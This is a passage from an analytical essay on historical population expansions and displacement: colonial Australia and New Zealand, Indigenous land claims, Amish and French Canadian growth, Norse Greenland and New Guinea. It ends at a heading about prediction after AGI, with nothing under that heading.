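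His strongest example is the Griqua, a mainly Khoikhoi-speaking people north of the Cape. After they turned to commercial herding in the 1810s and 1820s, they killed San foragers as readily as European colonists did. Race or European culture was therefore probably not the root cause, although the Griqua also got guns and horses through trade with the Cape, which could have had much the same effect as commercial herding. Other comparisons are less clear. Foragers suffered far less in Bechuanaland, now Botswana, where the market was weaker, but they also had stronger legal protection there. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the regime pursued genocidal policies against some foragers even though employers badly needed workers.

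Pastoralists won the Australian interior because wool paid well and because they had rifles, horses and a government that treated the land as theirs to lease. If Adhikari is right, neither births nor dense settlement explains their success. A sheep station needed only a handful of workers, so it might have supported fewer people than had lived there before. In the logistic model, K is the number of people the land can feed, but here sheep occupied the land, and most of the people who profited from them lived in coastal cities or in Britain. By the early 1890s Australia had about 100 million sheep and a little over three million settlers.

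#### Massacres and disease

Historians once disagreed sharply about how violent this frontier was. A team led by the historian Lyndall Ryan at the University of Newcastle, in New South Wales, spent years building a database of massacres between 1788 and 1930, using newspapers, police files, diaries and Aboriginal accounts. The database's *Introduction* defines a massacre as the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation. The threshold is six because foragers often lived in groups of about twenty, and losing almost a third of the group could leave the survivors unable to feed or defend themselves.

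The final release, in February 2025, lists 438 massacres with at least 10,657 deaths. SBS's *The massacre map's research into colonial-era violence has revealed its final grim toll* gives 10,374 of the dead as Aboriginal people or Torres Strait Islanders, who come from the islands north of Queensland, and 160 as colonists. The previous release had fewer sites but more deaths, at 11,257. The team lowered some very large estimates that rested on weak evidence from long after the event. Since October 2025 it has also put two sites under review, according to the University of Newcastle's *Updates and Changes* page, so the totals may still change slightly.

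Soldiers, police or other agents of the state took part in about half of the massacres. Courts convicted and hanged attackers for only one, at Myall Creek in 1838. The timing of the massacres largely matches the spread of stock farmers. In an earlier version of the figures, 29 of Tasmania's 34 massacres took place in the 1820s, 34 of Victoria's 49 in the 1840s, and 60 of Queensland's 118 in the 1860s and 1870s.

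Ryan (2023) goes further in *The Australian Wars*, attributing every massacre by colonists to their belief that Indigenous people had no sovereign right to their homelands. The database can't establish that, because it records only whether the killers were retaliating for an incident or attacked without one. But the belief helps explain why so few colonists faced trial.

Massacres account for only a small part of the population loss. Adhikari cites an estimate that Queensland had more than 250,000 Aboriginal people before colonization and lost over 90% of them, or at least 225,000, in the second half of the nineteenth century. The database's earlier figures include about 3,300 Aboriginal deaths in massacres there, or about 1.5% of that loss. The database leaves out killings of fewer than six people and any massacre for which the team found too little evidence. Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen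 have estimated more than 60,000 frontier deaths in Queensland by multiplying the number of police patrols by a typical death toll. Their estimate is much less certain, and it would still explain only about a quarter of the loss.

Disease and hunger must have caused much of the rest. Smallpox struck the people around Sydney in 1789, little more than a year after the first ships arrived, and later spread inland well ahead of the settlers. Adhikari thinks disease often killed more people than direct violence did, but was worst among those who had also lost their land and food. Jones and Ostler take a similar view of Native American epidemics.

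### Recovery and the return of old claims

The Māori population began to recover around 1900. Māori doctors, including Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck, led community health programmes, and people had gained some immunity to the new diseases. By the 1950s births exceeded deaths by more than 4% of the population each year, which Pool and Kukutai describe as close to the highest rate possible without immigration. Fertility then fell from 5.1 children per woman in 1972 to 2.8 in 1978.

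In June 2025 there were about 932,300 Māori, or 17.5% of New Zealand's population, according to Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026). RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* (2025) reports projections that the number will pass a million by 2033. These figures count everyone who identifies as Māori, including people who also identify with another group. Census officials in 1896 would have classified many of them differently, so some of the growth comes from the change in definition.

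In 1975 New Zealand's parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, and in 1985 it allowed claims going back to 1840. In most cases the tribunal can only make recommendations. Tribes then negotiate settlements with the government, which usually include an apology, money and some Crown land. In the 1990s Waikato-Tainui, whose land the government had confiscated in the 1860s, and Ngāi Tahu each received NZ$170 million. Settlements now total well over NZ$2 billion, a small fraction of what the land is worth. Since 1993 the tribunal has generally been unable to recommend the return of private land, so claims pose little risk to the families and companies that own most of it today.

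Indigenous Australians had no treaty to appeal to. In 1982 Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people from Mer, an island in the Torres Strait, went to court to establish that their people owned their land. Queensland's parliament tried to end the case in 1985 by abolishing, retrospectively and without compensation, any land rights the Meriam might have had. The High Court struck down that law by four to three because it conflicted with the national Racial Discrimination Act. In 1992 the court ruled by six to one that the Meriam people's title had survived British annexation. It rejected the idea that Australia had belonged to nobody, and held that native title could still exist wherever people had kept their connection to the land and no government had lawfully ended their title.

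Claimants have since established some form of native title over roughly two fifths of Australia, mainly in the dry centre, the north and the west. Much of it lets holders use land alongside a cattle or mining company but not keep others out. Claims can't cover privately owned land, and claimants have to show that they kept up their traditional connection to the land. The law is therefore least useful to the peoples whom settlers displaced most completely, such as those of Victoria's best farmland. The official estimate of the Indigenous population in 2021 was about 984,000, or 3.8% of Australians.

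The majority can still change the rules in both countries. In 2003 New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled that Māori could seek customary title to the foreshore and seabed. Parliament ended that right the next year and restored a limited form of it in 2011. When Australia's High Court decided in 1996 that native title could coexist with livestock farmers' leases, the federal parliament cut back native title rights within two years. But Australia has a written constitution that its courts enforce. In 2025 the High Court held that the constitution's guarantee of fair compensation for property covers native title that the federal government had overridden in the Northern Territory. New Zealand's courts can't strike down an act of parliament, so in this respect the country with the treaty gives its Indigenous people weaker protection.

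### What the treaty changed

The treaty probably slowed the loss of land. Māori still held about a quarter of the North Island seventy years after signing it, while the peoples of Victoria lost almost all their land in fifteen years. The treaty also obliged the Crown to pay something for most of the land it took, and to keep deeds and records that later claims could use.

Some of this difference would have existed without a treaty. Māori lived at several times the density of Aboriginal Australians, farmed, built fortifications and owned thousands of muskets by 1840. A government with 2,000 settlers could not have taken the North Island by force, so Britain had a practical reason to bargain with Māori. That reason weakened as more settlers arrived. The treaty lost most of its force in the 1860s, when settlers were numerous enough to control parliament and had British troops to fight for them.

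Since then, the Māori population has grown faster than the rest of New Zealand's. It has multiplied about 22 times since 1896, compared with about six times for everyone else, though the change in definition exaggerates the gap. Yet only about 5% of the country is under Māori title today, less than in 1920. New Zealand's courts and police protect the titles that settlers acquired, and Māori have not been able to overturn them by becoming a larger share of the population. Recognized property rights have therefore protected the settlers' descendants, who are now the slower-growing group.

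## The Amish and French Canadians: growth without conquest

New Zealand's courts and police now protect landowners from losing their land to a faster-growing people. The Amish have multiplied under similar conditions in North America. They are Christians, mostly of Swiss and German descent, whose ancestors began to settle in Pennsylvania in the early 1700s. They live in the countryside and refuse to fight in wars. French Canadians, whom Britain conquered in 1760, grew almost as fast on their farms along the St Lawrence River. Both peoples grew under laws that others ultimately controlled, and neither took land by force from the English-speaking majority around it.

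### Births and retention among the Amish

There were about 5,000 Amish in 1900, according to Amish America's *7 Million Amish by 2100?*, and 128,000 in 1992, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Trends 1992-2013*. The latest estimate, from Elizabethtown's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, is 421,200 in June 2026. That is growth of 3.6% a year since 1900, or a doubling about every 20 years. The United States as a whole grew more slowly in the nineteenth century, even with millions of immigrants.

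Almost all of this growth came from births. In records covering roughly 90% of the Amish, a team led by the demographer Cory Anderson of Penn State found only 154 people who had joined from outside in the past 70 or 80 years. The average Amish woman has 6.1 children, and about 85% of people born Amish remain so, which leaves about 5.2 Amish children per woman, or 2.6 per parent. If mothers are on average 29 when they give birth, the population multiplies by 2.6 every 29 years, or grows about 3.3% a year. At this family size, growth would stop if only a third of the children stayed.

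Retention was once much lower. In the second half of the nineteenth century, so many people left for less strict churches that the most traditional group, the Old Order, shrank by two thirds. Smaller losses continued well into the twentieth century. In the Geauga settlement in northeastern Ohio, the share of children who left the church fell from about 30% among those born around 1928 to 5% among those born around 1967 (Greksa and Korbin 2002).

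### Buying farms and founding settlements

The Amish gain land by buying it. When farms in an old settlement become too expensive, or a congregation disagrees over its rules, a few families buy land somewhere cheaper and others follow. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the year to June 2026 and now live in 33 US states and three Canadian provinces.

Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, measured this growth using household counts that local correspondents send to an Amish periodical. The number of households doubled every 20.5 years overall. Doubling took under 8 years in settlements founded since 2000 and almost 35 in those founded before 1980. Much of the difference comes from families moving from old settlements to new ones. Prehistoric farming populations also grew fastest at the frontier, but Amish families can only get farmland from owners who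 are willing to sell it.

The price of land is the main obstacle. In *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive* (1980), Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler argued that Amish culture survived largely because parents could set their children up on farms, and that rising land prices in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, threatened this. Many Amish men have since turned to carpentry, sawmills and factory work. Fewer than 40% of the Amish now live on farms, according to data in Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff's *Amish fertility in the United States* (2025).

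So far the move off the land has slowed growth less than one might expect. In Lancaster, the children of men who took up wage labour were more likely to leave the church, but in Geauga the share who left kept falling even as most men became wage labourers. *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement* (Greksa, 2021) found that fertility in Geauga fell by about 1.7 births per woman between 1924 and 2014, yet the settlement still grew by 3% a year over the last two decades of that period. Stone and colleagues found that Amish women nationwide have just over six children on average, with little or no decline since 2000, though they saw modest signs of birth control in the less strict groups.

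Overall growth has probably slowed a little, from 3.8% a year between 1992 and 2013 to 3.2% since 2017. The estimate for the latest year is only 2.5%, but the number of congregations rose by 5.5% that year, so a single year's figure is not very reliable.

### When would everyone be Amish?

The United States has about 342 million people. If the Amish keep growing at 3.16% a year, their average since 2017, the time they need to reach that number is

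t = ln(342,000,000 / 421,200) / ln(1.0316) ≈ 215 years

which gives the year 2241. At the latest year's rate it would take about 270 years. The demographer Lyman Stone did a similar calculation in *How Long Until We’re All Amish?* (2018), got a figure of over 200 years, and concluded that it would probably never happen.

The same formula gives more than 47 billion Amish by 2400, so the growth rate has to fall at some point. Farmland would run short much earlier. If a household has five people and 37% of households, about the present share, each farm 80 acres (32 hectares), the Amish would need about two billion acres by 2241, more than twice the farmland in the United States today. Nearly all of them would have to make a living outside farming, and nobody knows whether they would still have six children and keep 85% of them in the community.

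They would also run out of outsiders, to whom they now sell furniture and farm produce. Stone found that Amish fertility had tended to rise and fall with the national rate, both in Geauga's records for earlier decades and in national survey data since 2001. Because the Amish avoid most contraception and much of the surrounding culture, he suspected that the business cycle was responsible. If he is right, Amish family size depends partly on the outside economy.

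Extrapolation has worked well over shorter periods. Donnermeyer's projection, which started from 250,771 Amish in 2010, implies about 431,000 by mid-2026, only 2% above the estimated population. According to Peaceful Societies, he admitted that for ten years he had told himself the Amish couldn't keep growing at that pace, and that he had been wrong every year.

Other groups have done much worse against their forecasts. In a 2010 book, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that religious groups with large families would keep growing as a share of the population. *retrospective on shall the religious inherit the earth* checks how his examples have fared. Kaufmann cited a projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, which assumed growth of 30% a decade. The Mormon church grew by less than 20% in the 2010s, and the number of children it added each year fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000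 in 2019. Of the groups in the book, only ultra-Orthodox Jews and the Amish and their close religious relatives clearly escaped the general fall in births, so anyone who extrapolates from the Amish today is relying on one of the few groups whose growth lasted.

#### Selection for large families

A better argument for expecting fast growth to last is that the groups that have the most children and keep the most of them make up a larger share of the population in each generation. *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* reports 5.76 births per woman in the relatively liberal New Order and 7.79 among the stricter Andy Weaver Amish. According to *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, the New Order in Ohio kept 60% of its children in 2005 and the Andy Weaver group 97%. If these rates held, the New Order would multiply by about 1.7 in a generation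 and the Andy Weaver Amish by 3.8. If the two groups started out the same size, the Andy Weaver group would be more than twenty times as large as the New Order after four generations.

People who leave the New Order may join other Amish churches, so the real gap is probably smaller. Strict groups may also depend more on cheap rural land. But the selection effect is real, and it could offset some of the decline in less strict groups. It is less clear which traits it favours. The young people who stay may be those who value work, obedience and community. If so, they have large families because their neighbours do, and might stop if their neighbours stopped. France's history is a reason not to rely on selection. Religious families there have had more children than secular ones for over two centuries, yet France has become one of the less religious countries in the world because so many of those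 children left the faith.

### The revenge of the cradles

France founded its colony on the St Lawrence in 1608, and by 1760 it had about 70,000 people. Dillon reports in *Historical Demography of Canada, 1608-1921* that the Québécois who trace their origins to these colonists descend from 8,573 men and women. After the British conquest hardly anyone came from France, but Québec's population still grew thirteenfold between 1761 and 1851. Part of that growth came from English-speaking immigration, but French Canadians still made up about three quarters of the population by 1851, so their numbers had risen nearly tenfold, or by about 2.5% a year.

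Land was plentiful at first, most people married, and married women had seven or eight children on average. As the valley filled, the average farm shrank by a third, and children who could not get land moved to the cities or to the United States. About one in ten French Canadians emigrated to the United States between 1840 and 1940. Franklin's account of the English colonies, in which cheap land leads to early marriage and large families, also fits Québec.

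Some French Canadians came to see these births as a way to undo the conquest. They called it *la revanche des berceaux*, the revenge of the cradles. English-speaking immigrants had made French speakers a minority in Canada, but if French families stayed large enough, they might keep their share of the population or win back the majority. In 1890 Québec's government began offering free land to parents of twelve living children. It later switched to a cash premium, which 5,414 families had received by 1905, according to *Where Large Families Abound*, a 1912 Catholic newspaper article.

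Large families maintained French Canadians' share of Canada's population but did not increase it. People of French origin were about 31% of the population in 1871 and about 30% in 1961, because emigration and English-speaking immigration offset their higher birth rate.

The newspaper credited the large families entirely to Catholic faith, but Dillon's figures for Montréal in 1901 are evidence against this. French Catholics had 5.6 children per woman, while Irish Catholics had only 3.6, fewer than the Protestants' 3.9. Dillon attributes the gap to the French marrying younger. Nationalism is also a doubtful explanation. In *A Riddle Wrapped in a Mystery Inside an Enigma*, Levine and Savoie cite a study that compared Québec with other places and found little support for it, since many European countries with no conquest to avenge had had equally high fertility.

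#### A culture that its own children gave up

Québec's birth rate fell from nearly four children per woman around 1960 to about two by 1970 and about 1.4 in the mid-1980s, among the lowest in the world at the time. During the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, the provincial government took over schools and hospitals from the Catholic Church, many people stopped going to Mass, and the contraceptive pill became available. The birth rate fell without anyone conquering the French Canadians again or outbreeding them.

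Levine and Savoie argue that most Québec couples, like couples elsewhere, had been having fewer children since the late nineteenth century, but that this decline is hard to see in the average because a minority kept having very many. Early in the twentieth century, a quarter of families had nine or more children and produced half of all births. Levine and Savoie write that this minority then vanished "virtually overnight", when its children chose not to have such large families.

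A quarter of the families produced half of the next generation. If children had copied their parents, half of the next generation's families would have been very large. Those families would have produced three quarters of the following generation and nine tenths of the one after that. Instead, only 18.5% of married women born between 1911 and 1916 had even seven or more children. The large families' advantage in numbers counted for little because their children did not want large families.

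Few people expected this. Henripin's *From Acceptance of Nature to Control* quotes a well-known novel in which nothing in Québec has changed and nothing ever will. Henripin, the province's leading demographer, also found the future hard to predict. According to Termote's *Réflexions sur l’évolution du discours démolinguistique de Jacques Henripin* (2015), he worried about the prospects of Québec's French speakers in the 1960s and 1970s, was optimistic during the next two decades, and then grew pessimistic again.

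Québec's share of Canada's population has fallen from 28% in 1971 to a little under 23% today, according to *Demographics of Quebec*. The province is still overwhelmingly French-speaking. Births no longer guarantee this, so the province has relied on law, and since 1977 it has required most immigrants' children to attend French schools.

The Amish may be harder to change. They run many of their own schools, speak their own dialect, and keep out television and the internet. But the Catholic Church also ran Québec's French schools, and births there still fell. A more important difference may be that the Amish have no central authority. Each congregation sets its own rules, so if some start having smaller families, the others don't have to follow.

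### What happened to the neighbours

Amish growth has reduced other Americans' share of the US population by only about a tenth of a percentage point since 1900, and the number of other Americans has more than quadrupled in that time. A farmer who sells land to an Amish family gets paid for it and could have refused to sell.

Some local effects come closer to displacement. Amish buyers can push up land prices, which makes it harder for their neighbours' children to farm nearby. When there were about 251,000 Amish, Donnermeyer estimated that they made up 42% of the population of Holmes County, Ohio, and predicted they would be a majority within 15 years. Something similar had already happened in the Eastern Townships, southeast of Montréal. English-speaking settlers were the majority there until French Canadians moved in during the nineteenth century, buying farms and taking jobs in the mills.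 Many English speakers moved away, and some of their villages and churches emptied. A community can lose its separate existence this way even if every sale is voluntary.

Both peoples also benefited from earlier conquests. The Amish bought farms in Ohio and Indiana on land that the United States had taken from Native nations. Innu, Algonquin and other peoples hunted, fished and travelled in the St Lawrence valley, and the French Crown granted land there to colonists without buying it from them. *La population française de la vallée du Saint-Laurent avant 1760* describes the valley as free when the French began to clear it, because no settled population lived there. In the nineteenth century, French Canadian farmers and loggers pushed north into more Innu and Algonquin territory, so French Canadian growth did displace other peoples.

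Their English-speaking neighbours were safe partly because they had enforceable land titles and a government on their side. Such protection mattered to the growing groups too. In 1774 Britain let the French Canadians keep their religion, civil law and system of landholding. The Acadians, French farmers in what is now Nova Scotia, had also multiplied quickly, but this did not protect them from the British army. From 1755 Britain deported most of them, and settlers from New England took over their farms.

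The Amish depend on the state even more, because they will not use force to defend a farm, let alone to seize one. They also need the majority's tolerance. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. If the law required more schooling, more of those children might leave the Amish.

Tolerating the Amish is easier while they make up about 0.1% of the population. If they became the majority, they could rewrite the property rules, as New Zealand's settlers did. They have shown little interest in holding office, but a people of 342 million could hardly leave government to others. Holmes County is a much more limited test, because even an Amish majority there could not change Ohio's property law.

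## What the cases share and where they differ

The Amish have probably grown faster through births than any of the conquering peoples did, but they have displaced almost nobody. The table includes them to show what the conquerors had that the Amish lack.

| Case | Source of advantage | Gap in growth or density | Force and disease | Could the other side adopt the rival's methods? | Fate of people and culture | Duration | What stopped the expansion |
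|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatolian farmers in Europe | Crops and livestock | Density perhaps 5 to 20 times higher; gap in births uncertain | Extent of both unknown | Yes, but few did at first | Foraging societies disappeared; some foragers joined villages | About 2,500 years | Wetlands, rich coasts, cold |
| Northern Europe | Foragers: wetland food and some farming. Later migrants: unclear | Farmers had little edge in wetlands | Some killing; plague possible | Yes, in the Rhine-Meuse delta | Delta foragers absorbed farmers; later migrants largely replaced both peoples | Foragers held the delta for about 3,000 years | Poor farmland, for a time |
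| Bantu speakers | Crops, later iron | Probably denser than foragers | Force unknown; malaria may have helped | Partly, through trade and marriage | From near-total replacement to separate forager peoples | 2,500 to 4,500 years | Dry land in the far southwest; wetlands and tsetse flies locally |
| Nuer and Dinka | Kin alliances, initiation, a flood | No known gap in density | Raids; little sign of disease | Yes, and some Dinka kept their land | Many Dinka became Nuer | About 70 years | Copying, mixed communities, colonial rule |
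| United States | Immigration, credit, army | About 2.8% a year against decline | Both heavy | Yes, but the army removed the Cherokee anyway | Nations lost most land; many survived and recovered | About 300 years | Little land left; changes in law |
| New Zealand and Australia | Immigration, wool, control of the law | New Zealand's settlers grew 21% a year at first | Both heavy | Māori did; Aboriginal Australians had little chance | Heavy loss of land; both peoples recovered in number | About a century | Poor land; later, courts and claims |
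| Amish and French Canadians | Large families | About 3.6% and 2.5% a year | Almost none against English-speaking neighbours | Yes, but few wanted to | Neighbours kept growing; Québec gave up large families | Amish growth continues; Québec's lasted about 200 years | Québec's own children |

Bellwood (2011) points out in *Holocene Population History in the Pacific Region* that a declining population cannot supply successful colonists. Almost any lasting expansion therefore requires population growth, but growth can't explain why some growing peoples took land and others didn't. Cases in which a possible cause was missing are the most useful for explaining that difference.

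### Births and density

Farming raised the number of people that land could feed, and perhaps births as well, so its spread across Europe and Africa is poor evidence of which mattered more. The historian Ian Morris favours births. In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2022), he puts live births per woman at a little over four among foragers and close to seven under intensive farming. He thinks farmers reproduced so much faster that their DNA swamped the foragers'. The survey of 27 living societies by Page, Ringen and colleagues found no such gap. Even on Morris's figures, the extra children could survive only if the land fed them, so higher carrying capacity (K) must explain much of the farmers' expansion.

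The Rhine-Meuse delta and the Amish make it easier to separate the effects of density and births. In the delta, farmers had little or no advantage in carrying capacity (K), and the foragers stayed. The Amish have an advantage only in births, and their neighbours have stayed too. Both cases suggest that density mattered more than births.

Where foragers did not take up farming themselves, a higher carrying capacity (K) seems to have been enough to displace them from good farmland. But peoples who could use force did not need a higher K. The Nuer took Dinka pasture without being able to live more densely, and an Australian sheep station may have supported fewer people than the land had before.

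### States, credit and disease

In the United States, Australia and New Zealand, the settlers' births, immigrants, rifles, loans, courts and diseases came at roughly the same time, so these countries are weak evidence for any one cause. Europe's first farmers had no banks or armies, so displacement doesn't require either, but banks and armies do seem to explain why it happened faster in the later cases. Farming took about 2,500 years to spread across Europe, while livestock farmers seized most of Victoria in about 15 years.

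The Acadians and the Québec French were both French colonists in Canada with high birth rates, so birth rates can't explain why Britain deported the Acadians but not the Québec French. A more likely reason is that the Acadians had refused to swear an unconditional oath of loyalty shortly before a war with France.

The effect of credit is harder to separate from that of state power, because lenders seldom financed settlement that no government would defend. Adhikari's example of the Griqua, commercial herders with no colonial government of their own, is probably the best case for separating the two, but the Griqua also had guns, which complicates even that comparison.

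Disease killed very large numbers of people in the three settler countries, but it does not fully explain displacement in New Zealand, where settlers would have outnumbered Māori and controlled parliament even if the Māori population had never fallen. The role of disease is hardest to assess in Africa, where the farmers who may have spread malaria probably also lived more densely than the foragers.

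### Expansionist values

A good test of how values affect expansion would compare two peoples who differ in little besides their values. The Nuer and the Dinka come closest, but a flood helped the Nuer.

The Iban of Borneo are a similar case. According to Bellwood, these rice farmers spread along rivers across more than 850 km from perhaps the late eighteenth century to the early twentieth, absorbing the people who already lived there. The anthropologist Derek Freeman thought they mainly wanted untouched forest, which they cleared, harvested a few times and left. That suggests an expansionist culture, but their farming also rewarded expansion, because cleared plots needed long rests between crops.

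Bellwood groups the Iban and the Nuer with the Yanomamö of the Amazon and describes some of the peoples in their way as less aggressive. But nobody measured aggression separately from the expansion. If the only evidence that a people was aggressive is that it expanded, calling it aggressive doesn't explain why it expanded.

Highland New Guinea is evidence that warlike peoples need not spread far. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, cites an estimate that war killed 35% of men among the Mae Enga. Across several New Guinea peoples, the median rate at which clans died out was 16.7% a generation. A clan typically died out when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans. At that rate, fewer than one clan in a thousand would last a thousand years (0.833⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0007). Yet the island has more than a thousand languages. Turchin argues that so many survived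 because mountains and dense forest kept the wars small, so winners and losers usually belonged to the same language group. On the open Eurasian steppe, single language groups have repeatedly spread over thousands of kilometres.

Values seem to have mattered most between peoples with similar tools and numbers, and much less where one side grew many times more food or was backed by an army. "Expansionist" covers several different traits. The Amish have large families but refuse to fight, while Australia's pastoralists wanted pasture for their sheep and didn't need large families to get it.

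### Whether the winning culture lasted

Even when a people's values helped it win, its descendants did not always keep them. Morris attributes such shifts in values to changes in how societies get their energy. According to Stanford's summary of his 2015 book, *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, most people today approve of democracy and gender equality, while most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite.

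*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) describes how a society's energy source affects which values help it compete. Foragers move around and own little, so a band can easily walk away from a bully. Farmers have to stay put and divide up their work, and farming societies that accepted hierarchy could coordinate more people for both war and farming. Fossil fuels then gave an advantage to societies that let individuals use their initiative. Morris told Wiblin that energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of each choice of values without determining the choice, so societies that choose badly suffer for it.

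If Morris is right, success under one source of energy is weak evidence of which values will prevail under the next. People descended partly from Europe's first farmers still hold most of the continent, but they have largely stopped accepting kings and inherited rank, an attitude he thinks farming rewarded. They and the descendants of America's settlers have also stopped having large families.

A model of cultural change points the same way. The economist Nunn, in *History as evolution*, describes a society in which each person either copies someone from the previous generation or pays to find out what suits present conditions. The right choice brings a gain of β and the wrong one an equal loss, finding out costs κ, and in each generation there is a chance Δ that a shock resets the conditions. As long as Δ is below κ/β, the share of people who follow tradition settles at

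x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

With β at 1 and κ at 0.4, tradition guides 83% of people when Δ is 0.1, 36% when Δ is 0.3, and nobody when Δ is 0.4 or higher. Nunn also reports a test of this idea, which found that peoples whose ancestors lived in more stable climates placed more importance on tradition. Expansion takes the winners into new country, fills their land and sometimes makes them rich, so it may weaken the traditions that helped them expand. The Amish could be an exception because they work hard to preserve their way of life.

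Many critics think Morris gives energy too much weight. Ranalli argues that social organization matters more. Trading cities such as Athens and Venice had some fairly modern values long before fossil fuels. Morris says trade brought them extra energy, but Ranalli replies that a society of merchants gives people room for initiative however much energy it uses. He also objects that Morris leaves out herding peoples, whose values often include toughness, loyalty and honour. This is a serious gap here because the Nuer were herders.

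Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports a related objection from the classicist Richard Seaford, who thinks that Athens challenges the whole scheme. Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies, and that the question is how much simplification a problem requires. That is a fair reply for a history of the last twenty thousand years. But a theory with only three types of society explains little about contests within one type, such as when farmers from the south replaced the farmers at Bury.

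Québec gives some support to each side. The Quiet Revolution changed its institutions without a sudden change in its energy sources, so the fall in births during the 1960s fits Ranalli's view. But the earlier decline that Levine and Savoie describe began while Québec was industrializing, which fits Morris's view better. On either account, the French Canadians kept their land and language but lost the high birth rate that had made them multiply.

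A culture can also outcompete others without displacing anyone. Wiblin suggested to Morris that competition has weakened, because a rich country could now adopt wasteful values without anybody invading it. Morris disagreed, because he thinks people still see the disadvantages of their values when others do better, and that most eventually change.

### Expansions that failed

Historians and archaeologists mostly study expansions that succeeded, because these left languages, DNA and written records over large areas. Bellwood's three modern examples of migrating farmers and herders all gained territory, and so did the main expanding peoples in the table, at least for a time.

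This selection can badly mislead. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 communities have expansionist cultures, and that five of them spread widely, as do five of the other 900. Half of the ten successful expansions then come from expansionist cultures, even though 95% of such cultures failed to spread widely. Expansionist communities were still about nine times as likely to spread widely as the rest, so their values did help. Someone who knew only about the ten successes could not work out the failure rate or the ninefold difference.

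#### Norse Greenland

Norse farmers from Iceland settled southwestern Greenland around 985. They kept cattle, sheep and goats, sold walrus ivory to Europe, and at their peak numbered perhaps 2,000 to 3,000. Around 1200 the ancestors of today's Inuit reached northwestern Greenland from Arctic Canada and began to spread down the coast, hunting seals and whales. The Norse abandoned their northern settlement in the fourteenth century. The last written record of them in Greenland describes a wedding in 1408, and they had disappeared from the island by about 1450.

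The Norse in Greenland had iron and came from a much larger farming population. But the climate was cooling, which made it harder to grow hay, and trade with Europe was shrinking. They ate more and more seal, yet they don't seem to have adopted the Inuit's kayaks or methods of hunting through winter ice. The Inuit continued to live in Greenland by hunting after Norse farming had failed. There is little evidence that they drove the Norse out, and many of the Norse may have sailed away.

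#### Highland New Guinea

Austronesian speakers spread from Taiwan through the Philippines and Indonesia, and by Bellwood's account travelled 8,000 km, from islands in the northern Philippines to Samoa, in under a thousand years. Yet their languages are absent from most of New Guinea's interior. Summerhayes notes in *Austronesian Expansions and Mainland New Guinea* that most archaeologists think the Austronesian speakers skirted the mainland, where people had already lived for 50,000 years.

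New Guineans had started growing plants on their own. The National's *Farming did not erase genetic diversity* dates this to about 10,000 years ago. It also reports a study of 381 people from 85 language groups that found a sharp genetic divide between highlands and lowlands. According to LitCharts' study guide to *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond thought that established farming, polished stone tools and resistance to malaria protected New Guineans. Malaria can't have protected the highlands directly, because most of them are too cool for it.

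On the coast of Papua New Guinea, newcomers and locals eventually mixed. In *The impact of human dispersals and local interactions on the genetic diversity*, Nägele, Kinaston and colleagues (2025) studied ancient DNA from this coast and the nearby island of Watom. Two people on Watom still had only local ancestry at least 600 years after Austronesian speakers had reached the surrounding islands. Later people at one site on the south coast had 45% to 60% East Asian ancestry, while most people at a neighbouring site had about 20%. Nearly all the paternal lineages were local, and most of the maternal lineages came from the newcomers, much as in the Rhine-Meuse delta.

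The newcomers' influence spread further than their ancestry. *Earliest Pottery on New Guinea Mainland Reveals Austronesian Influences in Highland Environments* (Gaffney, Summerhayes and colleagues, 2015) reports signs of this influence in highland pottery from about 3,000 years ago. *Assessing Human Genome-wide Variation in the Massim Region of Papua New Guinea* reports that most languages in the islands off the southeastern tip of New Guinea are Austronesian, although most of the ancestry is not.

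Farming probably helped the highlanders keep their land, because newcomers could not live much more densely than the highlanders already did. The mountains must have helped too, but it is hard to say how much, since the highlands were both farmed and difficult to reach. The highlanders did not spread far themselves. Bellwood thinks this was because they grew tubers and fruit and had no cereals or domestic animals, so their population grew more slowly than China's.

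### Why the cases cannot give a probability

The cases are not independent, so counting them overstates the evidence that the faster-growing people usually wins. Both of the prehistoric European cases involve descendants of the same farmers. The settlers of the United States, Australia and New Zealand, the Amish and the French Canadians were all part of one expansion of Europeans overseas, and they grew wheat and raised sheep, which Anatolian farmers had brought to Europe. That leaves at most four separate histories. Even if the faster-growing people had won in all four, chance alone would produce that result one time in sixteen if each side were equally likely to win.

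The count also depends on where one case ends and another begins. Denmark could be part of a European case or a case of its own, and the United States could be one contest or several hundred, one for each Native nation. To estimate a probability, historians would need a list of comparable contests, including those in which little changed. Nobody has made such a list for expansions on this scale.

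The figures for New Guinea's clans are more useful because they count losers as well as winners. Turchin reports that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans went extinct each generation, depending on which people they belonged to. If the rate can differ almost twentyfold on one island, an average across seven cases from the past 8,500 years would be a poor guide to any particular contest.

Chance events add to the difficulty. In another of Nunn's models, a society can be stable with everyone producing or with many people living by theft. A temporary shock that makes theft pay better can permanently move the society from the first state to the second. If real societies behave this way, some outcomes in the table may reflect temporary shocks more than any lasting difference between two peoples. The flood of 1820 could be an example, since it opened land to the Nuer that they held long after the water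 receded.

Morris, who is usually willing to generalize, warns against projecting the past forward without understanding it. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he told the story of a turkey that finds corn waiting every morning for more than 300 days and concludes that mornings are safe. The next day is Thanksgiving, and the farmer kills it. More mornings of corn would not have helped the turkey unless it had learned why the farmer was feeding it. For the same reason, the causes of displacement in these cases are a better guide to a new contest than how often the faster-growing side won.

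## Whether the cases predict who would prevail after AGI

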